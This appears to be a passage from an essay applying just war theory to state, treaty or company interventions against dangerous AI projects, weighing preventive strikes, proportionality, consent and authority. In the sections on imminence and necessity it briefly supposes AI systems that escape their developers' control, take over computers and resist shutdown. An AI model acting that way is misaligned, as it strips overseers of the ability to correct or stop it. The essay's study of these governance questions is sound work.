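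The philosopher David Luban made a broader case against preventive attacks in *Preventive War* (2004). He argued that a general licence to attack future threats would make war much more common, because almost any state with a growing rival could use it. It could also license both sides to attack, because if one country may attack a rival that might become dangerous, the rival has good reason to fear an attack and may strike first. Luban allows a narrow exception for attacking a militaristic state that has a violent ideology and a record of violence and is building up the means to carry out its threats.

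A general licence to attack AI projects would have the same fault. If the United States may destroy Chinese data centres because China might build a superintelligence, China may destroy American ones, and with more reason while the Americans are ahead. Luban's exception would not help much, since an AI company can be careless without being violent or hostile. His argument is a weaker objection to a public rule with a measurable trigger, such as exceeding a limit on the size of training runs that applies equally to everyone. Under such a rule, a government could not attack just because a rival was catching up.

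Webster's standard, which requires an imminent attack, also fits AI badly. If a superintelligence could defeat any attempt to stop it, the last chance to act would come before its release, perhaps before training had finished, when nothing looked like an attack. But part of the reason for the requirement is that until an attack is imminent, there may still be time for something else to work. Anyone who wants to relax it therefore has to show that the last chance to act is close. It would be close if, for example, a project were about to finish training a system that nobody could expect to contain, and earlier versions had already escaped their developers' control.

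### Supreme emergency

Some interventions would deliberately harm people who had nothing to do with the danger. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the philosopher Michael Walzer argues that leaders may break even the rule against attacking civilians in a "supreme emergency", when the danger is imminent and exceptionally horrifying. His example is Britain in 1940, when a Nazi victory seemed close and bombing German cities was one of the few ways left to fight back. Britain lost that excuse once it had powerful allies and better ways to fight, and Walzer condemns the bombing that continued until 1945. He also thinks leaders who break the rule in a real emergency are still guilty of killing innocent people.

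The likely extinction of humanity would clearly be horrifying enough for Walzer's exception, but it is again hard to show that it is imminent. Most proposals for compulsion don't need the exception, because inspections and limits on chips do not kill anybody. Burning all the world's GPUs might need it, since people could die when hospitals lost their computers, and so might any strike that risked a nuclear war. Walzer's reasoning would also make the permission temporary, so whoever had used a harsh method would have to stop once a lighter one could hold rivals back.

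### Necessity, proportionality and last resort

An intervention is necessary only if the danger is real and nothing less harmful would remove it. Whether the danger is real depends on the hazard from rivals, which nobody has reliably estimated. The best evidence would come from testing particular systems. If independent teams found that a project's latest model could take over computers and resist shutdown, and could not find a way to contain it, there would be good reason to stop that project from training a more capable version, but no reason to stop other projects from training theirs.

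The intervention also has to use the mildest method that works. If refusing to sell chips would stop a project, bombing it is unnecessary. A strike would be necessary only if the project already had enough chips, was close to finishing, and no supplier, landlord or government could be persuaded or compelled to cut it off. This requirement is easier to meet for a strike on a secret project in a hostile country than for one on a company in California.

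Proportionality requires that the harm an intervention prevents outweigh the harm it does. With about 8 billion people alive, lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million lives on average. Suppose a strike has a 3% chance of starting a war that kills a billion people, an expected loss of 30 million lives. The strike is proportionate if it lowers the chance of extinction by one percentage point, but not if it lowers it by a quarter of a point, which would save only 20 million. Nobody can estimate the effect of a strike precisely enough to distinguish between these two cases.

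High stakes alone therefore do not show that an intervention is proportionate, since they would make almost any act seem worthwhile to someone willing to guess at the odds. Evidence that the strike would buy useful time would satisfy the test. Researchers would have to show that a few years of work would substantially reduce the number of faults they miss, and that rivals could not rebuild in a few months. There is also a case for demanding stronger evidence than the arithmetic alone requires, because the attacker would cause the deaths in a war, while the deaths it hopes to prevent depend on what somebody else may do.

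An intervention is a last resort if every alternative with a reasonable chance of working in time has failed. A government does not have to wait until force would be useless, but it should first have offered its rival a halt that both sides could verify and that did not simply preserve its own lead. The Soviets thought Baruch's offer failed this test, because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the new system was working. If a rival refused fair terms, that would be the most convincing evidence that only force was left. A state that is still racing can hardly claim to have exhausted the alternatives to attacking its rival, so the American government could not have claimed this in 2026, when it rejected a slowdown for its own companies.

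### Consent and disagreement

The engineers whose data centre is about to be destroyed would probably say their system is safe, and some experts would agree. The typical AI researcher in surveys considers catastrophe far less likely than Yudkowsky and Soares, who think it nearly certain. It is reasonable to object that nobody should suffer violence because of a theory that informed people reject. If strong belief in a disputed danger were enough to justify violence, opponents of genetic engineering or nuclear power could justify it too.

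However, people who never agreed to an AI race also bear its risks. A 5% chance of extinction is an expected loss of 400 million lives across every country, and hardly any of the people at risk have a say in what the leading companies build. Häggström's demand for majority consent before anyone launches a superintelligence therefore applies to racing as much as to intervening.

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but his colleagues' calculations indicated that it would not. Bostrom asks what would have happened if they had instead found a 1% chance that it would, and needed another ten years to rule it out. The Manhattan Project's leaders would have wanted to wait, but might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would build the bomb first. They would then have gambled with the lives of everyone on Earth, including people in neutral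 countries who had never heard of the project.

Both sides therefore impose risks without consent, but they don't bear the same burden of proof. A company that creates a new danger to everyone ought to show that the danger is acceptably small, as the builder of a nuclear power station has to. It has not shown this if experts still disagree about whether the risk is 2% or 40%. But their disagreement doesn't justify war, because if the risk is 2%, a war would probably do more harm than good.

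Disagreement about the risk of catastrophe weakens the case for violence much more than the case for regulation. Even someone who puts the risk at 2% could support inspections, licences and a limit on training runs. Supporting an attack that might start a nuclear war would require believing the risk is far higher, and the people that war would endanger would have good reason to demand more than the attacker's own estimate.

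People who would lose from a halt also have a claim. A mistaken halt could be lifted after a few years, but the deaths of patients in the meantime would be permanent. If a government compels everyone to wait, it owes these people a public explanation, a regular chance to challenge the evidence for the halt, and whatever benefits of existing AI it can safely provide.

### Treaty bodies, states and companies

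Citizens mostly accept that a government may enforce a law they voted against, because they can argue against it in public, challenge it in court and vote for someone who will repeal it. A state has this kind of authority when it stops a dangerous project within its own borders, if it acts through its laws. It does not need every engineer to agree about the risk, just as a fire inspector does not need the owner's agreement to close a building.

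A state's authority does not extend to a foreign laboratory. It can claim self-defence or the defence of others, but the UN Charter recognises self-defence only against an armed attack, and a training run isn't one. The Security Council may act against a wider range of threats to peace. But the United States and China can each veto the Council's decisions, so it could not authorise force against either of them. Baruch wanted to remove this veto for atomic weapons.

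A treaty body has a stronger case for coercing its members, who accepted the rules and penalties before anyone knew who would break them. It also relies on the judgment of several governments, which offers some protection against the unilateralist's curse. Its case is weaker against a country that never signed. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would lead an agreement meant to bind the whole world, and a country with no seat on the council could reasonably ask why two governments should make its laws. The treaty body could answer that it was protecting everyone, including that country's people, from a shared danger. This answer would be more persuasive if the rules applied equally to the treaty's leading members, the country could realistically influence those rules, and an independent court could hear its complaint.

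Broad agreement would still be difficult to gain. *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of nuclear diplomacy from 1944 to 1951, finds that radical schemes for control can win wide support, but this support may be "tenuous and cynical". A vote like the one for the Baruch Plan would give a treaty body little authority if member states had voted only to make a rival look unreasonable. Their willingness to let inspectors into their own laboratories would be better evidence of sincere support.

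A company has the weakest claim to use coercion. It has no jurisdiction over its rivals, the public cannot vote it out, and it would profit from their destruction. At most it could appeal to any bystander's right to stop a person who is about to kill someone. That right covers an immediate danger when the police cannot arrive in time, and the bystander has to answer for their actions in court afterwards.

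A laboratory that spent years preparing a pivotal act could not easily claim it had no time to ask anyone. Its best defence would be that it had shown governments the evidence and they had refused to act, but a refusal can also mean that the evidence is poor. If a rival were hours from releasing something catastrophic and no government could respond, the laboratory might be justified in disabling that one system. It would have to hand the matter to public authorities immediately afterwards, and it would have no right to decide who could build AI from then on.
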